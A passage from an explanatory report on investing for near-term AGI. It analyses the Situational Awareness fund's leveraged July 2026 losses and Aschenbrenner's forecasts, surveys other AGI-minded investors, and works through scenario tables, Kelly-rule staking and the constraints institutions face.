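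Both figures could be right at different times, because leverage rises as capital shrinks. After a 35% fall, the $160 of shares would be worth $104, but the fund would have only $33 of capital left. It would then own shares worth more than three times its capital without borrowing more.

### July 2026, step by step

The fund entered July with more risk than in the spring, because it had bought Micron and Sandisk heavily and reduced its puts on other chipmakers. Then AI shares fell as investors worried about data-centre spending and higher borrowing costs. Sandisk lost 47% in the month and Micron 29%, according to Wallstreetcn.

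The short sales should have offset some of the fund's losses, but they mostly added to them. 晓静 reports that the software and outsourcing companies the fund had bet against rose by 30% to 50%. The fund had also shorted Micron to protect its SK Hynix and Kioxia shares, but Micron fell much less than they did. That short position is hard to reconcile with the large Micron holding in the June 13F. The fund may have changed its position in July, or it may have been both long and short Micron, since a 13F leaves out short sales.

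Lenders then made margin calls, which are demands for more collateral. For example, suppose a fund holds $200 of shares, half of them bought with a loan, and the lender insists that the fund's own money make up at least 40% of their value:

1. The shares fall by 20% to $160. The fund still owes $100, so its own $60 is only 37.5% of the total.
2. It must find $4 in cash or sell $10 of shares to repay part of the loan.
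3. If it sells and the price drops another 5%, its own money falls below 40% again, and it has to sell another $11.

Other traders who know about the problem can make it worse by selling first. Aschenbrenner blamed part of the loss on traders betting against the fund's holdings and compared the episode to a bank run, as 张 reports in *华尔街“AI股神”7月单月亏67%，清仓后致信道歉*.

By Wednesday 29 July the fund was urgently looking for cash. Its lenders, including Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan, offered groups of its positions to other investors. The hedge fund firm Millennium was among the bidders, according to Wallstreetcn, but Citadel won and completed the purchase in less than a day. Citadel took only the shares that the fund had financed with borrowed money (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026, *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI*).

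That night the fund also agreed to sell its Anthropic stake for $3.5 billion to a group led by the venture firms Greenoaks and Sequoia. It backed out on Thursday morning, presumably because the Citadel sale had raised enough cash. Anthropic went public less than four months later at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, so the fund is probably much better off for having kept the stake.

Citadel paid about 10% less than the market price for $16 billion of shares, which cost Situational Awareness about $1.6 billion, or 4% of what it had managed in June. The discount therefore explains little of the 67% loss. But many of the shares rose as soon as news of the sale came out, by 15% to 29% according to 虎嗅网. Citadel's main fund was up about 0.45% for July before that week and finished the month up 5.9%.

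In August the US markets regulator subpoenaed Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Citigroup and Bank of America about the timing of trades. The inquiry was at an early stage, and the regulator had accused nobody of wrongdoing. The fund was soon investing again. Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*, reported a new $400 million bet on 6 August.

### How the fund could lose 65% and still be up for the year

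The fund's returns are consistent when converted into dollars, though they look contradictory. The table tracks $100 invested on 1 January 2026, using figures from 张, Wallstreetcn and Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*.

| Date | Reported return | Value of the $100 |
|---|---|---|
| End of May | Up about 270% for the year | $370 |
| End of June | Up 439% for the year | $539 |
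| End of July | Down 67% in the month | $178 |
| End of September | Down 65% in the quarter | $189 |

The client had gained about $89 by the end of September, which matches the reported 88.5%. The fund would have to gain 186% from there for the client to get back to $539.

A client who joined on 1 July was left with $35 of each $100 invested. Many clients may have joined late, because the fund grew from about $4 billion at the start of the year to nearly $40 billion in June. A 439% gain would have turned the $4 billion into $21.6 billion, so the rest was new money and any returns on it.

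If all the new money arrived at the end of June, clients had $22.4 billion in the fund then and about $14 billion left in September, a loss of more than $8 billion. If it all arrived on 1 January, they put in $7.4 billion and gained $6.6 billion. The fund would report the same 88.5% return in both cases, so its clients as a group may have lost money in a year when the fund was up.

### What Aschenbrenner told investors in November

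Aschenbrenner sent clients a 167-page letter on 24 November 2026, and a stock analyst later posted it online. It is one of the most detailed statements of belief in AGI by anyone who manages other people's money. As 凤凰网 describes them, its main forecasts are:

- By June 2027, Anthropic's model Claude does half of the company's research and development.
- By November 2027, Claude does 95% of it.
- By the end of 2027, automated AI researchers surpass human ones, and OpenAI and Anthropic have combined run-rate revenue of more than $1 trillion.
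- In 2028, full superintelligence arrives.

The letter's central claim is that AI will make about three ordinary years' worth of progress in 2027, with a range of two to six. Some of the evidence is strong. According to 晓静, the evaluation organisation METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that, by October 2026, AI's abilities on well-defined tasks were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with research.

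Going from there to 95% automation within about a year is much more speculative. Aschenbrenner admits that he assumed the curve behind the Claude forecasts rather than fitting it to data. He also accepts that researchers who produce 50 times as much code may run only about twice as many experiments, because experiments need scarce chips.

The revenue forecast is even bolder. The letter puts Anthropic's run-rate revenue at $81 billion in October 2026, well above the roughly $60 billion that its growth since August 2025 would suggest. Adding OpenAI's $50 billion brings the total to about $131 billion. That total would have to grow by about 16% a month to reach $1 trillion by December 2027, and OpenAI's sales had recently stalled.

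Aschenbrenner describes two ways to get there. The laboratories could collect about 3% of the world's $30 trillion in white-collar pay, or 50,000 heavy users could each spend $20 million a year on Claude. In November, his own fund was spending on Claude at a rate of about $18 million a year, and 20 people had joined the firm in 2026 alone. Even if those 20 were its only staff, the fund was spending less than $1 million a year per person, well below the $20 million in his second scenario.

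### Whether markets expect less than a year of progress

Aschenbrenner also argues that markets have priced in only 30–60% of a normal year's AI progress for 2027. He bases this on investors' forecasts that Anthropic's run-rate revenue will be $120–200 billion at the end of that year.

His figures can be approximately reproduced by assuming that revenue quadruples with each normal year of progress, which is about the growth rate that 虎嗅网 takes from the letter:

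- $81 billion × 4^0.3 = about $123 billion
- $81 billion × 4^0.6 = about $186 billion

By the same rule, three years of progress would multiply revenue by 64. Under a simple model in the letter, the two laboratories' revenue would then be $6.3 trillion. Aschenbrenner cuts this to about $2 trillion to allow for slow adoption by companies, and his main forecast is lower still.

This method assumes that revenue depends almost entirely on what AI can do. An investor who forecasts $160 billion in revenue for Anthropic might expect three years' worth of AI progress in 2027 but also think that rivals will force prices down or that customers will take years to adopt the new models. Investors expect much slower revenue growth than Aschenbrenner does, but we can't tell from their forecasts how fast they think AI will improve.

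The price of computing power allows a more direct comparison. Aschenbrenner expects AI chips to rent for hundreds of dollars an hour, because he thinks customers will pay for the value of the work the chips do. Nvidia's H100 chip rented for $3.10 an hour on 25 November, and traders on the prediction market Polymarket expected $2.16 in December 2028. The H100 will be an old chip by then, and that market may have few traders, but those problems alone can't explain a hundredfold difference.

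### Which companies he expects to fail

Aschenbrenner expects about 400 of the S&P 500 companies to end up worth little. He argues that most of a modern company's value lies in its staff's knowledge, its software and its patents, all of which superintelligence could copy or improve on. He thinks that Nvidia, Apple, Microsoft, Tesla and the drugmaker Eli Lilly could lose most of their value, and that bonds, property and gold will fall too. He gives the *Mona Lisa* as an example of a safe asset, because no AI can make a historical object obsolete.

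His fund is no longer betting on most of this. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the fund has stopped borrowing and suspended short selling, though he expects to sell short again one day. He thinks four in five large companies are nearly worthless but has no bets against any of them, so he is a clear case of someone who expects AGI but can't fully trade on it. In July the shares he had sold short rose while the shares he owned fell, and the combined losses nearly ruined him.

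The fund still owns the other half of the bet. After Anthropic listed, about 70% of the fund's portfolio was in listed shares and 30% in private companies. According to the letter, its main themes are Anthropic, memory chips and computing power, although Aschenbrenner said he might reduce the Anthropic holding.

### Replies to the letter

Gavin Baker of Atreides praised the letter but noted that all three themes depend on a few labs keeping their pricing power. If the labs lost it, they could not pay as much for memory or computing power, and the fund's holdings would fall together, as they did in July.

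Another objection is that Aschenbrenner applies his argument unevenly. He expects AI to make Nvidia's chip designs and software easy to copy, but the same AI could help rivals copy Anthropic's models. He answers that the leading laboratories resemble jet engine makers, which keep their pricing power while the airlines they supply compete away their own profits. Each new model can do work that older ones can't, so cheap copies of last year's model matter less. That is plausible while progress is fast and the leaders stay ahead, but DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have so far stayed close enough to put pressure on prices.

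The website FourWeekMBA checked some of the letter's facts. Aschenbrenner wrote that Nvidia had guaranteed the data-centre company Sharon AI at least $4.9 billion in revenue, but according to Sharon AI's filing, the guarantee is conditional and capped at $4.88 billion. This is a serious error because Sharon AI was the largest holding in the fund's September 13F. FourWeekMBA also disputed his claim that Anthropic had more than $200 billion in cash, since Anthropic's filing showed $131.9 billion at the end of September. But Anthropic raised more than $115 billion for itself when it listed in November, so he may have been right by the time he wrote.

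Aschenbrenner also has personal and financial ties to Anthropic. His wife is chief of staff to its chief executive, and the fund's stake in the company had risen almost fifteenfold since early 2025. בליזובסקי (2026), in *מכתב שדלף צופה קפיצת ענק בבינה המלאכותית ב־2027*, advises caution about the forecasts because of these ties. The conflict of interest makes Aschenbrenner's praise of Anthropic less reliable, but it is a weaker reason to doubt that he believes in AGI, because he published the essay before the fund existed.

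### SoftBank, ARK and other investors on record

SoftBank has invested much more money than Aschenbrenner. Its founder, Masayoshi Son, said in October 2023 that AGI would arrive within ten years. He later shortened his forecast to two or three years, and in February 2025 he said AGI would come much sooner than that. Son owns roughly a third of SoftBank and does not have to worry about clients leaving. By the end of 2025 the company had put more than $30 billion into OpenAI and owned about 11% of it.

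SoftBank's record shows that an investor can believe in a technology and still miss most of the profit. It sold a 4.9% stake in Nvidia in 2019 for about $3.3 billion. That stake would have been worth roughly $200 billion in late 2025. SoftBank later bought Nvidia shares again and sold them in October 2025 for $5.8 billion to help pay for its investment in OpenAI.

In 2022 Cathie Wood, the founder of ARK Invest, wrote that AGI could raise economic growth to between 30% and 50% a year within six to twelve years, one of the clearest forecasts of explosive growth by any fund manager. ARK's annual *Big Ideas* reports have since forecast much lower growth of about 7% a year by 2030, which is still more than twice the International Monetary Fund's figure.

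ARK's main fund gained about 150% in 2020, then lost 23% in 2021 and 67% in 2022, so $100 invested at the end of 2020 was worth about $25 two years later. Its largest holding for most of that time was Tesla, which Wood values mainly for its future driverless taxis. Although ARK expected AGI to transform the economy, the fund sold the last of its Nvidia shares in January 2023, just before the AI boom raised their price.

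Value Aligned Research Advisors is a hedge fund firm in Princeton, New Jersey. Two former quantitative traders, Ben Hoskin and David Field, founded it, and its backers have included the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who has funded a lot of AI safety work. In 2025 it managed about $3 billion in funds that invest in AI. Its name and backers suggest that it takes AGI seriously, but its founders have said little publicly about when they expect AGI, and the firm doesn't publish its returns.

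Baillie Gifford, an Edinburgh fund manager, has made long-term bets on AI without a firm-wide forecast for AGI. Its best-known fund, Scottish Mortgage, bought Nvidia in 2016, and the firm invested in Anthropic in 2025. James Anderson, who ran Scottish Mortgage until 2022, later estimated a 10% to 15% chance that Nvidia would be worth almost $50 trillion within a decade. A 10% chance of $50 trillion has an expected value of $5 trillion before discounting for the wait, which was more than Nvidia's market value at the time.

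### How much money is behind these bets

A rough total for these investors is less than $200 billion. SoftBank's figure assumes it still owns a tenth of OpenAI, and the figures for ARK and Scottish Mortgage are approximate.

| Investor | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | $125bn | A tenth of OpenAI at $1.25 trillion |
| ARK Invest | $30bn | All its funds |
| Scottish Mortgage | $20bn | The whole fund |
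| Situational Awareness | $14bn | Estimate for the end of September 2026 |
| Value Aligned | $3bn | Its AI funds in 2025 |

Boston Consulting Group estimated that asset managers worldwide oversaw $128 trillion at the end of 2024. The $192 billion total is 0.15% of that, or about 0.05% without SoftBank. The total includes many investments that have little to do with AGI, such as ARK's holdings in cryptocurrency companies, but leaves out investors who have bet on AGI without saying so publicly.

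Situational Awareness attracted a lot of money for such an unusual view. At nearly $40 billion in June, it held close to 1% of the roughly $5 trillion in the world's hedge funds. But the fund had gained 270% by May, and clients may have joined because of those returns rather than because they shared its view.

### What one fund's record can show

The fund's gains are weak evidence for its forecasts about AGI. SK Hynix would have profited from a memory shortage whether its chips were running chatbots or something close to AGI. The fund's holdings also rose and fell together, so its success amounts to one or two correct bets on AI suppliers.

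Luck is another possible explanation. Suppose 200 small funds each make a concentrated bet with a 1% chance of returning 400% in six months. There is an 87% chance that at least one succeeds, and people will hear about that one. Aschenbrenner's success is somewhat better evidence of skill than that fund's would be, because he published his reasoning about chips and power in advance.

The July loss is equally weak evidence against the forecasts. AI kept improving that month, and many of the shares recovered as soon as the forced selling ended. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, concluded in August that the problem was not the bet on AI but that conviction had led the fund to take positions that were too large. But a fund that survived July and kept borrowing might still have failed, since chip shares fell again in October and November.

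The fund's history shows that investors who are free to bet on AGI can still face tight constraints. Aschenbrenner had no benchmark, and his clients had chosen him for his views on AGI, but his lenders could demand cash within days. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 and borrows against volatile shares in 2026 could be forced to sell if the shares fall in between, even if the forecast is correct.

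His forecasts for the end of 2027 will be a better test of his views than his returns. If OpenAI and Anthropic are then earning $1 trillion a year, investors will have badly underestimated how fast AI revenue could grow. If AI is doing nearly all of Anthropic's research but the two companies earn only $300 billion, he will have correctly predicted AI's progress but overestimated the revenue it would bring in.

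## What would a portfolio built on near-term AGI hold?

A portfolio built on near-term AGI would hold more AI shares than an index fund does, a small amount in long-dated call options, plenty of cash, and few or no long government bonds. It would also keep much of its money in ordinary companies, because AGI could arrive without enriching the firms that build it. Most institutions already own the AI shares, but few are likely to own the options, and many rely on long bonds.

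### Five outcomes

An investor who expects AGI soon still has to work out who would profit from it, and what happens if it doesn't come. Five outcomes cover most of the possibilities:

- AGI arrives and AI firms keep the profits, because a few labs and their suppliers stay ahead of their rivals.
- AGI arrives but customers or governments get the profits, through low prices or high taxes.
- AGI arrives and property rights fail. A government might seize the labs, a revolution might cancel old claims, or AI might cause a catastrophe.
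- AI improves steadily without reaching AGI, and companies find it useful.
- AI spending collapses and takes the shares with it.

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Tangermann reports in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (2026).

The table shows how eight kinds of asset might fare over about five years, after inflation. It assumes that AGI would raise real interest rates, which economists dispute.

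| Asset | AGI, AI firms keep the profits | AGI, others get the profits | AGI, property rights fail | Steady progress, no AGI | AI bust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab shares | Large gain | Loss | Near-total loss | Mixed | Large loss |
| Chip and memory makers | Large gain at first, then disputed | Gain (disputed) | Near-total loss | Small gain | Large loss |
| Power and land | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Small gain | Small loss |
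| Software and services firms | Large loss (disputed) | Mixed | Near-total loss | Gain | Mixed |
| Long government bonds | Large loss | Large loss | Near-total loss | Little change | Gain |
| Gold | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Little change | Small gain |
| Cash | Small gain | Small gain | Near-total loss | Small gain | Small gain |
| Long-dated calls on AI shares | Very large gain | Total loss | Total loss | Mostly a loss | Total loss |

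### The reasons behind the entries

Lab shares depend most on who keeps the profits, and a lab with close rivals might keep very little. In *The Commanding Heights*, Manidis and Roberts (2026) expect new frontier models to become commodities within months. They point out that Gutenberg went insolvent and that the great railway fortunes went to people who never built a locomotive. Under steady progress, lab shareholders would gain only if revenue kept growing very fast, so the entry for that case is mixed.

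Chip and memory makers sell to every lab, so they could gain even if competition wiped out the labs' profits. Demand was still strong in the autumn. According to Huxiu's *周末两条刷屏内容都关于Anthropic，人类工作终结* (2026), Aschenbrenner wrote in his November letter that SpaceX, which rents about 325,000 processors to Anthropic, raised the price by around 60% in October.

The dispute is about what happens to chipmakers later. Aschenbrenner expects Nvidia to sell more chips over the next year or two than investors forecast. But he also wrote that the company "cannot survive in its current form for more than a few years" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Says Superintelligent AI Is About to Make Gold Worthless*). He thinks the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could earn several times its market value before factories designed by superintelligence replace it.

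This is why Aschenbrenner looks for companies that quickly earn back what it costs to buy them. Suppose a memory maker and a software company each cost $100 to buy outright. During a shortage, the memory maker earns $40 a year and the software company earns $4. If superintelligence makes both worthless after four years, the memory maker will have earned $160 and the software company $16. But memory makers usually spend much of their profit on new factories, and shareholders would never receive that money if the factories became obsolete too.

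Power companies could gain because AI needs electricity sooner than anyone can build new plants. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* notes that the wait for a large gas turbine had reached six years and manufacturers had sold out through 2027. In March, Fortune (2026) described Aschenbrenner's fund as a bet that electricity and computing capacity, rather than AI models, would hold AI back. In a bust, power companies would lose data-centre customers but keep supplying homes and factories.

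Software and services firms sell the kind of work that AGI could do. Buying data-centre suppliers and betting against weak software companies became known as the "Leopold trade", according to a New Yorker article quoted in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026). Whether AGI would cause software and services firms large losses is disputed, because some of them could benefit from cheap AI. Investors seemed to take that view when software shares rebounded in 2026.

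Aschenbrenner estimates that American companies outside finance are worth about $77 trillion. Physical assets account for $28 trillion and recorded intellectual property for $5 trillion. The other $44 trillion appears on no balance sheet. It is mostly staff knowledge and unrecorded intellectual property, which he expects superintelligence to copy.

Long government bonds would lose value if interest rates rose, just as Alphabet's 100-year bond would. If the rate on a new 30-year bond went from 5% to 10%, an existing bond paying 5% would lose about 47% of its value. In a bust, central banks would probably cut rates, which would raise bond prices. Cash would avoid the loss from rising rates because the interest it earns would rise too. Its owner could also buy shares cheaply after a crash.

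The buyer of a call option can lose only what they paid for it. Suppose a share trades at $100 and its price typically varies by 50% a year. Under the standard Black-Scholes formula, a two-year option to buy it at $200 costs about $10 if the safe interest rate is 4%. If AGI lifts the share to $500 by the time the option expires, the option pays $300, or 30 times its cost. If the share reaches only $190, the option expires worthless, even though someone who bought the share would have nearly doubled their money.

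Investors can't easily plan for the failure of property rights. A commenter on a LessWrong post, *How to (hopefully ethically) make money off of AGI*, argued that investors can more or less ignore apocalypse and global revolution when pricing assets, since nobody can hedge against either. That makes sense if every asset would become worthless, because a high chance of such a disaster might be a reason to spend more now, but not to prefer one share over another.

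But a government could take over the labs and leave other property alone. Someone who fears this should own fewer lab shares and more of other assets. Huxiu criticises Aschenbrenner for treating a government AGI project as almost inevitable while leaving it out of his investment timetable.

### Whether scarce assets keep their value

Most proposals assume that AGI would make thinking cheap, so money would flow to whatever stayed scarce. They disagree sharply about what that would be.

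The *Post-AGI Investment Framework*, an anonymous web page, recommends that if robots spread quickly, investors own only irreplaceable assets such as land, energy sources, water and mineral rights. If robots take another three to five years or more, it predicts that builders, maintenance firms and other businesses with skilled manual workers will be temporarily undervalued.

Aschenbrenner thinks even land and gold will lose value. Property is expensive partly because it is close to other buildings and people, and he expects robots to build cheaply anywhere. He also thinks AI could make asteroid mining possible in the early 2030s, which would make gold plentiful.

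His argument about property is better than his argument about gold. Cheap building would reduce the value of existing houses and offices, and a flat near an office district would be less appealing if few people worked there. But seafront land would stay scarce, and people who had grown rich from AI would compete for it. Farmland and sites with a grid connection could also become more valuable, so different types of land need separate forecasts.

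Asteroid mining by the early 2030s would require AI to transform spaceflight within a few years. NASA's largest asteroid sample so far weighed about 120 grams. The price of gold could fall before mining began if investors expected the new supply, but many people buy gold as protection from war and government failure. Another commenter on *How to (hopefully ethically) make money off of AGI* recommended holding gold, commodities or short-term government bonds in case a big war delayed AGI and hurt technology shares.

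Some economists expect trust to become scarce. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes an economy where AI can do any task that people can measure, so the price of that work falls towards the cost of running the computers. People still have limited time to check whether the AI did what they wanted, so profits move to companies that have reliable data for checking AI's work, can prove where information came from, or will pay if the AI makes a mistake.

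An investor who agreed with Catalini and colleagues might buy insurers that learned to cover AI's mistakes, as well as companies doing long-term research whose results are hard to measure. This portfolio would differ greatly from Aschenbrenner's. It would fail if AI became good at checking other AI, though Catalini and colleagues argue that such checks produce false confidence because the systems share blind spots.

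More generally, Manidis and Roberts expect the most lasting wealth to go to owners of positions that AI must pass through before it becomes useful. Those positions are hard to identify in advance. A hospital network might hold one because it controls access to its patients and must give permission before AI is used there, or it might be just another AI customer whose competitors can use cheap AI to undercut it.

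Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to create more than $500 trillion of wealth and destroy about $500 trillion. If both figures were right, someone who owned a share of every asset would have roughly as much wealth as before, so an investor's gains or losses would depend heavily on which assets they chose.

### Portfolios people have published

Forum writers proposed AGI portfolios well before most professionals did. *Investment idea*, written after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, suggested a basket of technology shares weighted towards AI. The post described transformative AI as plausible within 10 to 50 years and based its argument about profits on models being expensive to train but cheap to run.

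The fullest forum proposal is *How to (hopefully ethically) make money off of AGI*, a 2023 discussion whose participants included NoahK and Zvi. They assumed that nearly any form of AGI would make the economy grow very rapidly, and looked for assets that would follow growth. Their main ideas were:

- shares in TSMC, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML and Nvidia, at 3% to 5% of the portfolio each
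- a technology or AI index fund, at about 20%
- a bet against long-dated bonds, which would profit if interest rates rose

A reader later calculated that buying shares in the six companies in proportion to their market values would have returned about 60% a year by late 2024. Another reader calculated that these picks had a Sharpe ratio of 2.0, which is the return above the safe interest rate divided by the volatility of that return. That reader's former hedge fund had required a ratio of at least 2 for new trades.

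One of the AI index funds mentioned in the discussion did much worse, returning 12% in 2024, about half as much as the S&P 500. It kept each holding below 2% of the fund, and its largest holdings included a carmaker and a company that mostly owned bitcoin. So investors with the same beliefs about AI could get very different results depending on which fund they bought. The good results came from a boom in chips and cloud computing, so they don't show how the portfolio would perform if AGI arrived.

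Readers also questioned the bet against bonds. If the economy grew explosively, the Federal Reserve might create money to hold interest rates down. Bond prices could then stay high while inflation destroyed their real value, so betting against them would gain the investor little. Betting against inflation-linked bonds would avoid part of this problem, but one reader warned that fewer people trade them and they cost more to borrow.

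Aschenbrenner's fund now bets on robots as well as Anthropic, memory chips and computing power. It also owns shares in Bloom Energy, whose fuel cells let a data centre make its own electricity instead of waiting for a grid connection. The fund no longer borrows or sells short, but 晓静 reports that it still uses options. Buying options would avoid margin calls like July's, because the buyer pays in full at the start and never owes more.

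### How much to stake

Suppose a claim costs 5 cents and pays $1 if AGI arrives by a certain date and nothing if it doesn't. For an investor who thinks there is a 20% chance of that, the claim is worth 20 cents, four times its price. But an investor who staked everything on it would have an 80% chance of losing it all.

The Kelly rule, which the engineer John Kelly published in 1956, gives the stake that maximises long-run growth. It treats doubling and halving the investor's wealth as equally important. For a claim of this kind, the rule is:

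stake = (p − c) ÷ (1 − c)

Here p is the probability the investor assigns to AGI and c is the price of a claim. In the example, the stake is (0.20 − 0.05) ÷ (1 − 0.05), or about 15.8% of wealth. With $100, the investor spends $15.80 on 316 claims and keeps $84.20. If AGI arrives, the investor has about $400.

| Investor's belief | Stake | Value of $100 if AGI arrives | Value of $100 if it doesn't |
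|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Nothing | $100 | $100 |
| 8% | 3.2% | $160 | $97 |
| 20% | 15.8% | $400 | $84 |
| 50% | 47.4% | $1,000 | $53 |

The stake falls by four-fifths when the belief drops from 20% to 8%, so an overconfident investor can bet enough to lose money even on an underpriced claim. If the true chance is 8% and the investor stakes 15.8% of their wealth, repeated bets like this one would shrink that wealth by about 5% each time, on average. Staking half as much would roughly break even. If the true chance were 20%, the half-sized stake would still achieve more than four-fifths of the best possible growth rate. For this reason, many investors who use the Kelly rule stake half of what it recommends, or less.

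Nobody can repeat a bet on AGI, which will arrive at most once, but investors make many different bets over a lifetime, and the same rule protects them from losing too much on any one. Aschenbrenner has adopted a similar principle since July. "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never," he wrote in his letter, as Dina reports.

The formula also assumes that a dollar is equally useful with and without AGI. A reader of the LessWrong discussion argued that if AGI goes well, money made beforehand will hardly matter, because AI will provide for everyone. Andrew Chen's hedging model assumes the opposite, with each dollar becoming about 3.2 times as valuable to a household whose income AI has reduced. One rough way to allow for this is to multiply the weight on AGI by w, the relative usefulness of a dollar after it arrives:

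adjusted belief = w × p ÷ (w × p + 1 − p)

| Usefulness of a dollar after AGI | Adjusted belief | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter as much | 5.9% | 0.9% |
| Half as much | 11.1% | 6.4% |
| The same | 20.0% | 15.8% |
| 3.2 times as much | 44.4% | 41.5% |

Of two investors who both give AGI a 20% chance, one could therefore reasonably stake 1% of their wealth and the other 40%. NoahK pointed out that most readers' careers are probably their most important asset. An analyst who expects AI to take over financial analysis has more reason to buy the claim than someone who is already rich, because the payment would replace a lost salary.

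### Why no clean claim on AGI exists

Investors can't buy a contract that pays out if AGI arrives, at least not at a size that would interest a pension fund. The buyer and seller would first have to agree on what counts as AGI. Nvidia's chief executive declared in September that it had arrived, with no immediate change to most people's work. A contract that paid when OpenAI announced AGI would depend on when OpenAI chose to announce it, which might not be when AGI arrived.

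The seller would also have to be able to pay. A bank that sold 100 billion of these claims would owe $100 billion in the same year that AGI might put many of its borrowers out of work. The buyer would need to set aside collateral for years. Before the payment became useless, somebody would have to judge whether AGI had arrived.

Delay also lowers the claim's value. If the payment comes after five years and safe investments earn 5% a year, a 5-cent price equals 6.4 cents at the time of payment. For an investor who sees a 20% chance of payment, the Kelly stake falls from 15.8% to 14.5%.

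Shares and options are imperfect substitutes because their value also depends on profits, taxes and interest rates. One LessWrong reader suggested buying S&P 500 call options that last more than five years, since these don't require choosing a winner. They would pay off if AGI made listed companies more valuable overall, but not if Aschenbrenner were right that about 400 of the 500 companies will end up worth little, unless the other companies gained more than those 400 lost.

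### What stops professional investors

Professional investors who bet on near-term AGI could lose their clients before it arrives. A 20% chance of AGI over five years is equivalent to about 4.4% a year, which leaves an 87% chance that it won't arrive in the first three years. Even if the five-year chance is 50%, there is a 66% chance that it won't arrive in the first three. At a typical three-year review, the client would probably have seen the strategy's costs but not the gains expected once AGI arrives. Prices could rise earlier as other investors became convinced, but they could also fall for unrelated reasons.

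Elon Musk made a similar point about Aschenbrenner's letter. According to 凤凰网, he agreed that superintelligence and robots would far surpass anything people do, but said timing matters enormously when the curve swings so violently.

A fund that spends 3% of its assets every year on options that expire worthless will lose 14% over five years from those purchases alone. The options may also be overpriced. One LessWrong reader cited evidence from 2013 that long-dated calls with very high exercise prices lose a lot of money on average, possibly because people who like gambling push up the price. If so, the fund could be right about the odds of AGI and still overpay.

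Volatility reduces growth even without options. If a fund gains 50% and then loses 50%, its average yearly return is zero, but $100 has become $75. The yearly growth lost is roughly half the square of the volatility, which is 1.1 percentage points at 15% volatility and 4.5 points at 30%. A concentrated AI fund with 30% volatility therefore needs an average return about 3.4 points higher than an ordinary fund with 15% volatility to grow as fast.

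Many mandates also forbid parts of this portfolio. A pension scheme may tell a manager to buy only listed shares, with no options, private stakes or bets on falling prices. A manager hired to run government bonds can usually buy shorter bonds than the benchmark but can't switch to shares in memory-chip makers. A manager who expects AGI would have to persuade the trustees to change the whole scheme, and they would probably ask for evidence that doesn't yet exist.

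A pension fund has particular trouble giving up long bonds, because it holds them to match the pensions it has promised. If the fund sells them and interest rates fall, it could have too little money to pay those pensions. If AGI instead leaves the fund with a huge surplus, its members may receive little more than the pension they already expected, and any extra may come when they need money least.

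### An AGI portfolio beside an ordinary one

The example below compares an ordinary fund with one built on near-term AGI. The ordinary fund has 60% in a world share index and 40% in long government bonds. About a fifth of the index is in the Magnificent Seven, so they make up about 12% of the fund. The later columns show each holding's value after five years as a multiple of its starting value. All of these multiples are guesses.

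| Holding | Ordinary fund | AGI fund | AGI, AI firms profit | AGI, others profit | Steady progress | Bust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI shares | 12% | 25% | 5 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Other shares | 48% | 45% | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Long bonds | 40% | 0% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Cash | 0% | 27% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Call options | 0% | 3% | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $100 in the ordinary fund | | | $122 | $95 | $126 | $99 |
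| $100 in the AGI fund | | | $256 | $111 | $123 | $76 |

The AGI fund does better in both AGI outcomes. When others get the profits, its AI shares and options lose money, but it still does better because it holds no long bonds. The bonds' multiple of 0.6 would require interest rates to rise from 5% to about 15%, so this advantage depends on the disputed link between AGI and interest rates.

Suppose AI firms keep the profits in half of the cases where AGI arrives, and that without AGI the odds of steady progress rather than a bust are 5 to 3. An investor who gives AGI a 20% chance would expect an average of $121 from the AGI fund and $114 from the ordinary one. With an 8% chance, the averages are $112 and $115. The averages are equal at a chance of about 12%, so even an investor who takes AGI quite seriously could reasonably choose the ordinary fund.

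Institutions already hold some pieces of the AGI fund:

| Piece | How common among institutions |
|---|---|
| Large chip and cloud companies | Very common, mainly because indexes include them |
| Power companies and property | Common, usually for income and diversification |
| Lab shares | Spreading since Anthropic listed, but still a small part of most funds |
| Large cash holdings | Rare; fund managers in Bank of America's November survey held 3.6% on average |
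| Portfolios without long bonds | Rare among pension funds and insurers |
| Long-dated calls on AI shares | Probably very rare outside hedge funds |
| Bets against firms that sell office work | Mostly limited to hedge funds |

Many investors would hold the common positions in this portfolio even if they didn't believe in AGI. The less common positions are better evidence of that belief, especially a decision to give up long bonds. A pension fund that gave them up because it expected AGI would be taking a large risk with its members' money, and its trustees would have to explain the decision in writing.
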